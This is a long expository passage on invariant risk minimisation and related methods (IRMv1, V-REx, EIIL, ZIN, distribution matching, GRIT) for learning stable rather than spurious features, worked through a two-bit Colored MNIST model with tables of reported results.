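In the two-bit model the correlations are 1 − 2α for shape and 1 − 2β for colour.

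| Feature | Correlation at β = 0.1 | Correlation at β = 0.2 | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Colour | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 |

The median is 0.1, which happens to equal γ here. The separate ranges are more useful because they show which feature varies. The median can also mislead. If only ten of a network's hundred features responded to colour, the median would stay near zero however much the colour link changed.

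Sampling error limits what the ranges can show. With n images per environment, the standard error of the difference between the two colour correlations is about 1/√n, which is 0.006 with 30,000 images and 0.1 with 100. With 100 images, the two shape correlations would also typically differ by about 0.1 by chance. Flip rates of 0.14 and 0.16 would cut the colour range to 0.04, and detecting it equally well would take about 25 times as many images, in line with the 1/γ² rule.

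A large range in a feature's correlation with Y does not prove that the feature is spurious. Suppose that Y is X₁ plus noise with variance 10, and that X₁ has variance 10 in one environment and 40 in another. The regression coefficient is 1 in both, but the correlation rises from 0.71 to 0.89, a range almost as large as that of colour.

For images, Zhou and colleagues first train a model with ERM and then apply the diagnostic to its last hidden layer. Using an invariant model would make the result misleading. When they trained IRM on coloured digits, the diagnostic fell from 0.040 after 5 passes through the data to 0.011 after 29, even though the environments had not become more alike. The representation was probably losing its colour information.

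### What the experiments support

Zhou and colleagues tested the theory on simulated data, usually with four environments and 20 features, four of which were stable. They changed one condition at a time and measured what share of the features a method selected were truly stable.

| Change | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|
| γ from 0.1 to 0.6 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| Examples from 200 to 2,000 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
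| Stable features from 8 to 3 | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| Signal-to-noise ratio from 1 to 10 | 0.75 | 0.93 |

Choosing four of the 20 features at random would score 0.20 on average, so at γ = 0.1 the selection was no better than chance.

The evidence from images is weaker. The next table gives accuracy on the worst-performing group for low and high diversity. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, the task is to recognise blond hair, and gender is the spurious feature. In Waterbirds, the task is to tell land birds from water birds, and the background is the spurious feature.

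| Data | ERM, low | ERM, high | IRM, low | IRM, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | 0.54 | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.84 |
| CelebA | 0.76 | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| Waterbirds | 0.68 | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.86 |

ERM ignores environment labels, yet it gained about as much as IRM from the "high diversity" setting on the digits, and more on CelebA and Waterbirds. For CelebA and Waterbirds, that setting removed a bias the environments had shared, which weakens the shortcut for every method. These results therefore do not isolate the benefit of comparing more varied environments. The digit scores also cannot be compared with those on standard Colored MNIST, because the labels must have been less noisy. A model trained on greyscale images reached 93% with 2,000 examples, well above the standard ceiling of 75%.

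Zhou and colleagues also argue that diverse environments and ample data may not be enough, because finding the stable features could take too much computation. They assume that no efficient algorithm can find a hidden combination of a few variables that predicts the label. They build environments in which the label depends on such a combination, and add one spurious variable whose correlation with the label varies in strength across environments. An exhaustive search finds the stable combination from a moderate number of examples, but an efficient algorithm that did the same would contradict the assumption.

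The difficulty in this construction is finding the predictive combination, which would be just as hard with no spurious variable present. The construction needs only two environments, and the spurious variable's covariance with the label visibly changes between them. The theorem is therefore about the difficulty of learning stable features at all, and it is less relevant to image tasks where ordinary training already finds both stable and spurious features. In the simulations, exhaustive search matched the accuracy of the best efficient method with up to 27 times fewer examples, but it had only 4,845 combinations to try because it was choosing four features from 20.

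### Inferring environments that nobody recorded

Many datasets arrive without any record of their environments. Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2020), in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, propose a method, EIIL, that reconstructs a useful division from the mistakes of an ordinary model:

1. Train a reference model with ERM and freeze it.
2. Give every training example a probability of belonging to each of two environments, and adjust these probabilities to make the IRM penalty of the reference model as large as possible.
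3. Train a new model from scratch with an invariant method, using the inferred environments.

If the reference model relies only on the spurious feature, the split that most violates invariance separates examples where that feature matches the label from those where it doesn't. On Colored MNIST, ERM is close to a colour-only model, so EIIL can approach the last row of the first table, where the contrast in colour is much sharper than between the original environments. On Waterbirds, EIIL put most of the birds on unusual backgrounds into one environment and improved worst-group accuracy by 18% over ERM.

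The method depends on ERM picking up the spurious feature. In *ZIN*, Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022) give a case where it doesn't, using a twin of Colored MNIST. Colour matches the label in 85% of the twin's images in every training environment, while shape matches it in 80% of images in one environment and 70% in the other, so colour is stable and shape is spurious. After pooling, the twin has the same joint distribution of shape, colour and label as the original, so no method that uses only the pooled data can determine which feature is stable. Lin and colleagues prove that such a twin exists for pooled data in general.

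They then trained several methods on both datasets. In the test environment, the spurious feature matches the label only 10% of the time. The table gives test accuracy in percent.

| Method | Environments given | Colored MNIST | Twin with stable colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | no | 14.5 | 80.1 |
| EIIL | no | 67.2 | 17.8 |
| IRM | yes | 66.4 | 84.7 |
| ERM on the stable feature only | no | 72.1 | 85.0 |

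EIIL matches IRM on the original but fails on the twin, because it treats the stronger feature as the spurious one in both. IRM succeeds on both because it can use the environment labels to tell which feature is spurious.

Other methods make a different assumption. Heterogeneous risk minimisation combines inferring environments with invariant learning so that each step can inform the other. According to Lin and colleagues, it assumes that spurious features differ more between clusters of the data than stable features do. In their simulated classification task, where the spurious correlation changed over time, its accuracy stayed at 50%, no better than guessing.

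ZIN, the method of Lin and colleagues, uses side information Z about each example, such as when or where someone collected it. A small network turns Z into weights for a chosen number of environments. For each environment, ZIN measures how much the loss would fall if the classifier were refitted to that environment alone, and it adds these reductions to form a penalty. Training adjusts the small network to make the penalty large, and adjusts the encoder and shared classifier to make both the prediction error and the penalty small.

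Lin and colleagues prove that ZIN selects exactly the stable features, under some technical assumptions, if Z meets two conditions:

- Once the stable features are known, no division based on Z gives further information about the label.
- For every spurious feature, some division based on Z changes its relation to the label.

If the first condition fails, ZIN can discard stable features, and if the second fails, it can keep spurious ones. The first condition fails when the auxiliary variable is the label itself or one of its direct causes or effects. It also fails when each example gets its own freely chosen weight, as in EIIL, because such weights can sort the examples by label. EIIL avoids this problem on Colored MNIST only because it sorts examples by whether their label agrees with their colour, which leaves the link between shape and label intact. The proofs cover linear representations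 and selection among given features, but not general neural encoders.

In one version of the simulated task, ZIN received only the time of each example and reached 85.4% in the worst test environment. IRM with the true environments reached 85.5%, ERM 57.3% and EIIL 16.8%. On CelebA, with smiling as the label and gender as the spurious feature, ZIN's worst-case accuracy rose sharply with more side information, from 47.6% with one annotation, such as whether a person looks young, to 63.5% with four and 67.3% with seven. IRM, which received the gender labels, reached 75.0%.

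*Out-of-Distribution Generalization for Total Variation Based Invariant Risk Minimization* (Wang, Lai and Zhong, 2025) extends ZIN by learning the penalty weight during training instead of fixing it in advance. This changes how strongly training enforces invariance, but the division into environments still comes from the side information, so the quality of that information presumably matters as much as before.

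More side information does not help if it is the wrong kind. Lin and colleagues predicted types of land cover in Africa from satellite data collected elsewhere. ERM was 58.3% accurate, and EIIL, which used no side information, was 64.8% accurate. ZIN reached 66.1% when it divided the training data by location, but only 62.5% when it used climate. Climate affects what grows in a place, so it carries information about the label and breaks the first condition.

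## Choosing an objective for the invariant part

The training objective should reward accurate prediction and discourage features whose link to the label changes across environments. Most objectives add a penalty, weighted by λ, to the ordinary training loss. They differ in what the penalty compares across environments, and the wrong comparison can lead the encoder to keep spurious features.

### From IRM to IRMv1

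Write Rₑ(w∘Φ) for the loss in environment e of a classifier w on top of a representation Φ. IRM in its original form is the problem

minimise Σₑ Rₑ(w∘Φ) over Φ and w, where w must also minimise Rₑ(w∘Φ) in every training environment e.

This problem has two levels because checking a candidate Φ means training a classifier to its optimum in each environment. The encoder changes at every training step, so the check would have to be repeated each time. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore replace the constraint with a penalty that is zero when w is optimal in an environment and positive otherwise.

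An obvious candidate is the squared distance between w and the environment's own optimal classifier, which for least squares is E[ΦΦᵀ]⁻¹E[ΦY]. The regression example with X₁ and X₂ shows why this works badly. Let the representation be (X₁, cX₂), where c sets how much of the spurious variable gets through, and let w = (1, 0), so that the prediction is X₁. The penalty should steer c towards zero. But the optimal classifier in an environment with noise variance σ² is

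(1/(σ² + 1), σ²/(c(σ² + 1))),

and its second weight grows without limit as c shrinks, to compensate for the smaller input. The table gives the resulting penalty for σ² = 10, next to that of a better candidate.

| c | Squared distance to the optimal classifier | Squared violation of the normal equations |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 83.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.65 | 100 |
| 10 | 0.83 | 10,000 |

The distance is zero at c = 0 but very large at small nonzero c, and it falls as c grows. Gradient descent would therefore make the encoder use more of X₂. The better candidate avoids the matrix inverse by penalizing the squared difference between the two sides of the normal equations, E[ΦΦᵀ]w = E[ΦY], which an optimal least-squares classifier satisfies. Here the penalty equals c²σ⁴, which is smooth, and gradient descent on it would move c toward 0.

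The encoder could still drive the penalty toward zero without becoming any more invariant. Multiplying Φ by a small number γ and dividing w by γ leaves every prediction unchanged but multiplies the penalty by γ². Arjovsky and colleagues prevent this by fixing w in advance. In principle, this loses no generality, because the encoder can absorb any invertible change to the classifier.

The fixed classifier can even be the single number 1. For linear predictors and convex, differentiable losses, Arjovsky and colleagues prove that a coefficient vector v comes from a representation with one shared optimal classifier if and only if

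vᵀ∇Rₑ(v) = 0 in every environment.

For the rule v = (1, 0), which uses only X₁, the gradient of half the squared error is (0, −10) in one training environment and (0, −20) in the other. More weight on X₂ would lower the error, so ERM would add it. But the rule still passes, because both gradients are perpendicular to v and rescaling the rule would not lower the error in either environment.

The representation is now itself the predictor, f, and the objective is IRMv1:

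minimise Σₑ [ Rₑ(f) + λ · (dRₑ(w·f)/dw at w = 1)² ].

For the loss ½(f − Y)², the derivative is E[f²] − E[fY]. It is zero when we cannot reduce the environment's loss by multiplying all the predictions by a common factor. This test is weaker than full invariance, and that weakness causes some of the failures that the next section examines.

### The training loop

Arjovsky and colleagues give a short implementation. Each training step runs as follows:

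1. In each environment, shuffle the examples and multiply the model's outputs by a dummy weight equal to 1.
2. Compute the loss of every example and divide the losses into two halves.
3. Differentiate the mean loss of each half with respect to the dummy weight. The product of the two derivatives is the environment's penalty.
4. Add the mean losses of all environments to λ times their penalties, and update the model, but not the dummy weight, to reduce the total.

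The square of one noisy derivative is positive on average even when the true derivative is zero. Using two independent halves removes this bias because their errors cancel on average. Step 4 also differentiates the derivative from step 3, so the software must keep the step 3 computation in memory.

The example code multiplies the loss by 0.00001 and leaves the penalty unchanged, which is equivalent to a λ of 100,000. The original Colored MNIST experiment used about 91,000. The two-bit model helps explain why such large weights are used. ERM's predictions are slightly underconfident in the first environment, where colour is more reliable, and slightly overconfident in the second. The best single scaling factor for them is 1.07 in the first and 0.92 in the second. Squaring these discrepancies gives a total penalty of only 0.0036, while switching to the shape rule adds 0.314 to the total loss.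 The shape rule therefore has a better objective than ERM only if λ exceeds 87, and predictors between the two can still have a better objective than the shape rule when λ is well above that.

Using a large λ from the first step can also push a model towards always predicting 0, which has no penalty either. Suppose a model uses only shape and predicts +s or −s. Its penalty in each environment is (s² − 0.5s)², which is zero at the correct value of 0.5 and at 0. When λ exceeds 16, the objective has a second minimum close to zero, and if λ is very large and s starts below about 0.25, training shrinks s towards that minimum. Newly initialized networks often have small outputs, so a warm-up with little or no penalty gives them time to learn something predictive before λ is raised.

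Other researchers use warm-ups with other penalties. In *An Information-theoretic Approach to Distribution Shifts*, Federici, Tomioka and Forré (2021) started training every model in their comparison with a small λ and then raised it slowly. In *Deceptive Risk Minimization*, Majumdar (2025) found that a few initial passes of ERM improved results on coloured digits.

### Equalising the losses

IRMv1 asks whether each environment would prefer different predictions. Krueger, Caballero and colleagues (2020), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, ask only whether the model does equally well everywhere. Their V-REx objective is

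Σₑ Rₑ(f) + λ · Var(R₁(f), …, Rₘ(f)),

where m is the number of training environments.

It is based on a form of extrapolation. A model's error on a mixture of two environments is the weighted average of its errors on each, and weights outside 0 to 1 describe environments more extreme than either. On Colored MNIST, a colour-only rule is wrong in 10% of cases in one training environment and 20% in the other. Weights of −7 and 8 give an error of 90%, which matches the rule's error in the test environment. A shape-only rule is wrong in 25% of cases whatever the weights.

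In a related method, MM-REx, the researcher sets the lowest weight that any training domain's error can have, and training minimises the worst weighted error over all permitted combinations. A lowest weight of 0 gives GroupDRO, which selects colour because its worst error is 20%. If the lowest weight is below −0.5, colour's worst error rises above shape's 25%, so MM-REx selects shape.

Krueger and colleagues reused IRM's settings for Colored MNIST and changed only the penalty. Test accuracy was 68.7% for V-REx, 66.1% for MM-REx, 66.9% for IRM and 22.3% for the version without extrapolation. IRM's results varied by 2.5 points between runs, so the first three scores are hard to tell apart.

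V-REx had a clearer advantage when the mix of labels, digits or colour shades also differed between environments. In a search over 340 settings under strong imbalance, IRM never beat guessing. V-REx beat it in 4.4% of settings when labels were unbalanced, 23.7% when digits were and 2.0% when shades were, so its success depended heavily on tuning. *Risk Variance Penalization* (Xie, Ye and colleagues, 2020) slightly modifies the variance term and derives a scheme for choosing its weight.

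Equal loss is the wrong target if some environments are inherently harder than others. In the regression example, a predictor w₁X₁ + w₂X₂ has the squared error

σ²[(1 − w₁ − w₂)² + (1 − w₂)²] + w₂².

The error is the same for σ² = 10 and σ² = 20 only if w₂ = 1 and w₁ = 0. A strong variance penalty therefore discards the stable variable, X₁, and predicts Y from X₂ alone, with an error of 1 in both environments. Even ERM kept a weight of 1/16 on X₁. IRMv1's penalty, however, is zero for the stable rule in both environments. In Krueger and colleagues' experiments, V-REx likewise did poorly on linear tasks in which the noise in Y varied between environments, while IRM succeeded.

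Unequal label noise can break the penalty on coloured digits as well. If the colour flip rates stay at 0.1 and 0.2 but the shape flip rate is 0.2 in the first environment and 0.3 in the second, the error of the shape rule varies as much as that of the colour rule. Among predictors with the same squared loss in both environments, the best has a loss of about 0.49, barely below the 0.5 from always predicting 0. IRM has no exact solution here except that constant prediction, because the higher shape flip rate lowers the mean label given shape +1 from 0.6 to 0.4. IRM works under unequal noise only if the noise does not change the conditional mean, as in the regression example.

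### Matching distributions

Domain-adversarial training compares the representations themselves. It adds a discriminator, a second network that tries to tell from Φ(X) which environment an example came from. The discriminator learns to minimise its own loss, while the encoder and classifier minimise

Σₑ Rₑ(w∘Φ) − λ · (loss of the discriminator).

If the encoder succeeds, its output contains no information about the environment. CORAL pursues a similar aim without a second network, by penalising the squared difference between the covariance matrices of the representation in two environments:

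‖Covₑ(Φ) − Covₑ′(Φ)‖².

Conditional domain-adversarial training also gives the discriminator the label, so the encoder only has to remove information about the environment that the label does not already provide.

Federici and colleagues express these aims as mutual information, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. Plain matching reduces I(e; Φ) to zero, matching given the label reduces I(e; Φ | Y) to zero, and the condition behind IRM corresponds to I(Y; e | Φ) = 0.

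On the two-bit model, plain matching selects colour, which is the wrong feature. Half the images are red in every environment, so colour alone meets the matching condition. Shape alone also meets it, but the two bits together do not, because shape and colour agree in 70% of images in one training environment and 65% in the other. The encoder can therefore keep only one bit, and it keeps colour because colour predicts the label better. Matching given the label excludes colour, since 90% of the images with label 1 are red in one environment and 80% in the other.

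The next table compares the penalties on the standard two-bit environments. The first column of numbers gives the squared loss summed over both environments. Each rule uses the best predictions for the pooled data.

| Rule | Loss | IRMv1 penalty | Variance of losses | Same distribution | Same distribution given the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape and colour (ERM) | 0.436 | 0.0036 | 0.0026 | no | no |
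| Colour only | 0.510 | 0.0098 | 0.0049 | yes | no |
| Shape only | 0.750 | 0 | 0 | yes | yes |
| Always 0 | 1.000 | 0 | 0 | yes | yes |

The zeros do not prove that nothing else could satisfy IRMv1 or V-REx, so this needs a separate check. Let a be the prediction when both bits are +1, and b the prediction when shape is +1 and colour is −1, with opposite signs for the opposite inputs. IRMv1's penalty is zero in both environments if

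- 0.7a² + 0.3b² = 0.65a − 0.15b
- 0.65a² + 0.35b² = 0.55a − 0.05b

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives a² − b² = 2(a − b), so a = b or a + b = 2. The second case has no real solution, and the first gives only the shape rule and the constant 0.

The same steps for V-REx give a = b or a + b = 4, but predictions large enough to satisfy a + b = 4 have a loss of at least 1.5 in each environment. V-REx also selects the shape rule when α = 0.1, the case where Kamath and colleagues found that IRMv1 fails. *Pareto Invariant Risk Minimization* (2022) analyses a combination of the two penalties for that case.

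Representations can sometimes be matched given the label without knowing which environment each example came from. Majumdar assumes only that the data are in the order they were collected. The method measures the distance from each representation to its nearest neighbour with the same label, and uses these distances to bet against the hypothesis that the sequence comes from one unchanging distribution. The capital from these bets stays small if the distribution doesn't shift and can grow quickly if it does, so the method uses it as the training penalty.

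In one test on a sequence of coloured digits, the colour flip rate was 0.1 in the first half and 0.4 in the second. The method did about as well as IRM, which was given the point where the rate changed. It also handled a two-variable task in which the flip rate rose continuously from 0 to 0.3. The penalty can only remove variation that the sequence contains. For example, if table colours vary only in blue and green during a robot's training, a change in red may still mislead the robot.

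### Compressing the representation

A feature can look stable in every training environment and still change later, as the sum of two spurious features did in an earlier example. In 2021, Ahuja and colleagues addressed this by combining IRM with an information bottleneck, a penalty on how much information the representation contains:

Σₑ [ Rₑ(f) + λ · (IRMv1 penalty)ₑ ] + γ · H(Φ(X)),

where H is entropy and γ is a second weight. If the stable features already determine the label, any further feature adds entropy without improving the prediction, so the penalty removes it.

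*Conditional entropy minimization principle for learning domain invariant representation features* (2022) adds a penalty on H(Φ(X) | Y), the entropy of the representation given the label. Its theory assumes that the representation is a linear mixture of stable and spurious features, that the two are independent given the label, and that the stable features vary less within each label than the spurious ones.

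The paper compares the methods on two sets of coloured digits. The first has one class for each digit, and its colours are unrelated to the label at test time. The second is the standard test with 25% label noise. The table gives test accuracy in percent.

| Method | Ten digit classes | Standard Colored MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 60.3 | 17.2 |
| IRM | 61.5 | 16.5 |
| ERM with entropy penalty | 71.8 | 17.7 |
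| IRM with entropy penalty | 71.8 | 18.4 |
| IRM with both entropy penalties | 85.7 | 17.5 |

On the ten-class task, the entropy penalty helps ERM as much as it helps IRM, so the gain comes from compression, and invariance adds no measurable benefit. All the methods fail on the standard test, partly because their settings were tuned on validation data from the training environments, where a model that uses colour scores best.

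The two-bit model shows another possible cause. Because of label noise, shape has a conditional entropy of 0.81 bits given the label, compared with 0.61 for colour in the pooled data. The assumption that stable features vary less is therefore false on this test, and the conditional penalty favours colour. The plain entropy penalty favours neither feature, because each has an entropy of exactly one bit.

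### Comparing individual examples

Supervised contrastive losses work on examples rather than whole environments. They pull together the representations of examples with the same label and push the others apart. For an example i with a representation zᵢ of length 1, the usual loss is

−(1/|P(i)|) Σ log [ exp(zᵢ·zₚ/τ) / Σ exp(zᵢ·zₐ/τ) ],

where the outer sum runs over the set P(i) of other examples with the same label, the inner sum runs over all other examples a, and τ is a constant that controls how sharply the loss separates near and far examples. *Supervised Contrastive Learning of Environment-Invariant Representations*, whose exchanged digit and colour blocks appeared earlier, belongs to this family.

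On Colored MNIST, drawing the same-label examples from different environments is not enough to make the loss favour stable features. Two images with the same label, one from each training environment, have the same colour in 74% of cases and the same shape bit in 62.5%, so pulling them together rewards colour more than shape. The loss needs same-label pairs that differ in the spurious feature, or a separate penalty on differences between environments.

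Bai, Currie and colleagues (2025), in *GRIT*, start from pairs that do differ in this way, such as the same digit in red and green. Their method has four steps:

1. Pass both members of each pair through a frozen, pretrained encoder and subtract one representation from the other, which gives a difference δⱼ.
2. Average the matrices δⱼδⱼᵀ over the k pairs to get the pair covariance.
3. Find the r directions in which the pairs differ most, which are the leading eigenvectors of this matrix.
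4. Remove these directions from every representation and train a classifier on what remains.

In the two-bit model, the difference within such a pair is (0, 2) or (0, −2). The pair covariance is 0 for shape and 4 for colour, so removing one direction removes only colour.

A common alternative, prediction consistency, keeps all directions and penalises unequal outputs within pairs:

(λ/k) Σⱼ (wᵀδⱼ)².

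Imperfect pairs affect the two methods differently. Suppose the shape coordinate also differs within pairs by random noise with variance 0.1. The consistency penalty then includes a term of 0.1λ times the squared weight on shape, so a λ large enough to suppress the weight on colour also reduces the weight on shape. The projection leaves shape unchanged, as long as colour remains the direction of greatest difference within pairs.

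Bai and colleagues combined both methods with eight training objectives, using 256 pairs of coloured digits and 240 pairs of Waterbirds pictures, where each Waterbirds pair shows the same bird on land and water backgrounds. The table gives scores for four of the objectives, in percent, as test accuracy for the digits and accuracy on the worst group for the birds.

| Objective | Digits, no pairs | Digits, consistency | Digits, GRIT | Birds, no pairs | Birds, consistency | Birds, GRIT |
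|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 17.0 | 57.2 | 67.9 | 52.7 | 66.8 | 70.1 |
| IRMv1 | 59.9 | 61.3 | 70.3 | 47.8 | 77.9 | 78.8 |
| V-REx | 54.8 | 60.0 | 68.2 | 48.3 | 78.1 | 81.0 |
| GroupDRO | 30.9 | 61.5 | 68.0 | 79.8 | 81.7 | 81.9 |

ERM with GRIT beats IRMv1 and V-REx without pairs on both datasets. On Waterbirds, those two penalties without pairs do worse than ERM. GroupDRO gains little from pairs there because it already receives groups defined by bird and background. The comparison favours pairs in one respect, because building them requires knowing which feature is spurious. Selecting settings also required held-out colour environments for the digits and group labels for the birds.

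The pairs must cover every spurious feature. In UrbanCars, both the background and a nearby object predict the type of car. GRIT reached 56.7% on the worst group with 256 pairs that varied only the background, and 43.8% with 256 pairs that varied only the object. With an even mix of the two, it reached 71.9%.

### Which condition fits which data

Wang and Veitch prove that ideal pairs work under every causal structure they consider. If a researcher can produce every version of an input that differs only in spurious factors, and forces all the versions to have the same representation, training finds the best predictor that ignores those factors. In practice, nobody can list all the versions, and a careless change can alter the content, as when changing a bird's colour changes its species. Without ideal pairs, the right penalty depends on how the data were generated.

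In Wang and Veitch's framework, a hidden spurious factor affects the input but not the label. A hidden common cause links this factor to the label, and only the distribution of that common cause changes between environments. They show that three kinds of causal structure fit this description. The retinal photographs, medical tests and product reviews described earlier are examples, and they differ in how well a predictor built on the stable features transfers:

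- If the label causes the stable features, as with the photographs, matching given the label fits. The predictor can get worse in a new environment only to the extent that the shares of the labels change.
- If the stable features cause the label, as with the medical tests, IRM fits, and the same predictor is optimal in every environment.
- If the common cause affects the label directly, as with the reviews, plain matching fits, but even a perfect representation comes with no guarantee that one predictor works everywhere.

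Standard Colored MNIST cannot distinguish the first two cases, because "the label determines the shape, with noise" and "the shape determines the label, with noise" produce the same two-bit data when both labels are equally common. Wang and Veitch separated the cases by making the training environments unbalanced. They used four of these, with colour flip rates between 0.05 and 0.2, and a balanced test environment with a flip rate of 0.9.

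The first experiment generated the label before the features and varied the share of +1 labels from 10% to 90% across environments. Shape still matched the label in 75% of cases, but the mean label given shape +1 ranged from −0.5 to 0.93, so shape no longer met IRM's condition that this mean be the same in every environment. IRMv1 learned to predict +1 only if both bits were +1, which was right in 42.5% of test cases. When the examples were weighted so that both labels counted equally in every environment, IRMv1 again learned to predict the label from shape and was right in 75% of test cases.

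The second experiment reversed the causal direction, so that the label followed from the shape and the share of each shape varied across environments. IRMv1 now found the shape rule without reweighting, but with the same reweighting as before it produced a model that always output 0. It failed because reweighting made the relationship between shape and label differ across environments. In the two most unbalanced environments, an example with shape +1 has label +1 with a true probability of 0.75, but after reweighting the probability is 0.875 in one and 0.56 in the other. Balancing labels therefore changes the causal assumption, and Wang and Veitch note that researchers often do it when using IRM without reporting it.

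Federici and colleagues reached a matching result with images. They compared standard Colored MNIST with two variants, one where the frequency of each digit differs between environments and one where the frequency of each label does. Because colour and digit class capture everything that matters in these images, they could optimise each condition exactly, in addition to training the usual networks.

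- On the standard version, the conditions behind IRM and behind matching given the label both reduced the test error.
- With varying digits, only IRM's condition did. Matching given the label failed because the digits themselves differ between environments.
- With varying labels, only matching given the label worked without discarding everything in the picture.

The networks often did not reach these ideals. IRM's practical version was far from the best solution on both unbalanced datasets, and conditional adversarial training was unstable on the one with varying labels. Choosing the right condition is therefore necessary, but training may still fail to satisfy it.

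For many datasets, the causal direction is disputable. One view of handwritten digits is that the writer's intention causes the pixels, so the label comes first. Arjovsky and colleagues present the opposite view for most image classification, where people assign the label after looking at the picture, so the picture comes first. The two views lead to different penalties for the same images.

The choice is clearer when the input is an X-ray and the label is a biopsy result, because the label does not come from someone reading the image. Comparing label proportions across environments also helps. If they are equal, any representation that has the same distribution given the label in every environment also meets IRM's condition, so matching given the label is the stricter choice. If they differ, the researcher has to decide whether the label or the stable features changed first.

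| Objective | Information needed | What it penalises | When it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| IRMv1 | Environments | Gains from rescaling the predictions in one environment | The mean label given the stable features changes, for instance because label shares shift |
| V-REx | Environments | Variance of the losses | Some environments are inherently noisier |
| Domain-adversarial training, CORAL | Environments | Differences in the distribution of the representation | The spurious feature is equally common everywhere, or the stable one is not |
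| Matching given the label | Environments, or the order of collection | Differences in that distribution within each label | The stable features vary within a label, for instance because some digits become rarer |
| IRM with information bottleneck | Environments | IRMv1's penalty plus the entropy of the representation | The stable features leave the label uncertain |
| Supervised contrastive loss | Labels | Distance between examples with the same label | Examples with the same label usually share the spurious feature |
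| Prediction consistency | Pairs that differ only in spurious features | Unequal outputs within a pair | The pairs are noisy or miss a spurious feature |
| GRIT | The same pairs and a pretrained encoder | Nothing: it removes the directions in which pairs differ most | The pairs miss a spurious feature, or stable and spurious features share directions |

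## Finding out why the invariant part still uses colour

The trained encoder may still use colour even with a suitable objective and varied environments. Raising the penalty weight λ helps if the penalty was too weak, but it makes matters worse in two of the failures below, so it is worth finding the cause before raising λ.

### A false solution that uses colour

IRMv1's penalty is zero in an environment when multiplying all the predictions by the same factor cannot lower the loss. The shape rule meets this condition. When shape predicts the label very reliably, some rules that mix shape and colour meet it too.

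Kamath and colleagues demonstrate this in the two-bit model with a shape flip rate α of 0.1 and colour flip rates β of 0.2 and 0.25. Let the prediction be w₁X₁ + w₂X₂, and write a = 1 − 2α and b = 1 − 2β for the correlations of shape and colour with the label. The penalty is zero if

w₁² + w₂² + 2ab·w₁w₂ = a·w₁ + b·w₂.

Only b differs between the environments, so subtracting one environment's equation from the other's leaves

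2a·w₁w₂ = w₂.

One possibility is w₂ = 0, which gives the shape rule or the constant prediction 0. The other is

w₁ = 1/(2a) and w₂ = ±√(½ − 1/(4a²)).

The square root is real only if a² is at least ½, so the extra solutions exist only for α below 0.146 or above 0.854. Standard Colored MNIST has an α of 0.25, so it doesn't have them. Léon Bottou, one of the inventors of IRM, supplied this derivation after Kamath and colleagues found the solutions numerically.

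The table compares the predictors for α = 0.1. "Scalar IRM" is the limit of IRMv1 as λ grows, which is the rule with the lowest training loss among all rules with zero penalty.

| Predictor | Weight on shape | Weight on colour | Loss at β = 0.2 | Loss at β = 0.25 | Loss at β = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.692 | 0.246 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| IRM in its original form | 0.8 | 0 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
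| Scalar IRM | 0.625 | 0.331 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |
| Always 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Scalar IRM relies on colour more than ERM does, and it has a higher loss when the colour link reverses. Accuracy would not show this, because shape determines the sign in all three trained predictors and colour only affects the confidence. Each predictor is therefore right 90% of the time in every environment. Kamath and colleagues give 0.28 for ERM in the last column, but their predictions imply 0.30, which leaves the ranking unchanged.

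The mixed rule passes because two errors cancel. When shape and colour are both +1, it predicts 0.956, but the mean label is 0.946 in the first environment and 0.929 in the second. When shape is +1 and colour is −1, it predicts 0.294, but the means are 0.385 and 0.5. The first prediction is too high and the second too low, so no single scaling factor can improve both. A researcher can detect this by grouping examples with similar outputs and comparing each group's mean label with its output, separately in each environment. A model that passes this stricter check for every group in every environment satisfies IRM's original condition.

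More environments of the same kind do not help. Both sides of the penalty equation are linear in b, so if they agree at two values of b, they agree at all of them. The training loss then determines whether IRMv1 picks the shape rule or the mixed rule. The mixed rule's loss is 0.25 − 0.165b, which is below the shape rule's 0.18 whenever β is less than about 0.29. IRMv1 would pick the shape rule only if β averaged between 0.29 and 0.71 over the training environments, which would require collecting data where colour is much less predictive.

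Increasing λ does not help either. As λ rises from zero, the best solution moves smoothly from ERM to the mixed rule and relies more on colour, so colour use that increases with λ is a useful warning sign. The same problem occurs with cross-entropy, but only when α is below about 0.077.

Kamath and colleagues then trained networks on coloured digits, with 100 random choices of settings. On the standard task, IRMv1 had a clearly lower test loss than ERM. With α = 0.1, the two did about equally badly, and the networks with the best training objectives had test losses close to that of always predicting 0. The two-bit model predicts that exact IRMv1 solutions do worse than ERM here, but the trained networks did not, probably because training does not reach those solutions. IRMv1's disadvantage was more visible in a network that processed colour and the greyscale image in separate branches, which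 is closer to the two-bit model, especially when colour was the stable feature.

Comparing the losses themselves excludes the mixed rule, because its loss differs between environments (0.151 and 0.167) and the shape rule's does not. But the difference is so small that, if training enforces IRMv1's condition exactly, the weight on the variance of the losses has to exceed about 600 before the shape rule has the lower total loss. Pareto IRM works on this problem by treating the training loss, the IRMv1 penalty and the V-REx penalty as three goals and looking for a solution where none can improve without worsening another.

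The original form of IRM avoids the false solutions, but it can still select a poor rule when several rules are truly invariant. Kamath and colleagues construct environments indexed by a number θ between −1/6 and 1/3. For every θ, the mean label is 0.3X₁ given X₁ and 0.3X₂ given X₂. No invariant rule can use both variables. The rule based on X₁ has a loss of 0.47 in every environment. The rule based on X₂ has a loss of 0.47 + 0.09θ, which rises with θ because X₂ is more often 0, and so uninformative. If θ is negative in all the training environments, IRM selects the rule based on X₂, whose loss in new environments can approach 0.5, the loss of a constant prediction.

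### Small samples leave only a constant

In a finite sample no rule is exactly invariant. Kamath and colleagues imitate sampling error by taking three environments with α = 0.25 and β = 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and shifting their (α, β) values slightly to (0.245, 0.105), (0.255, 0.195) and (0.251, 0.302). Scalar IRM finds the shape rule in the exact environments but returns the constant 0 in the shifted ones. A deviation of 0.005 in the shape flip rate is typical of a sample of about 7,500 images.

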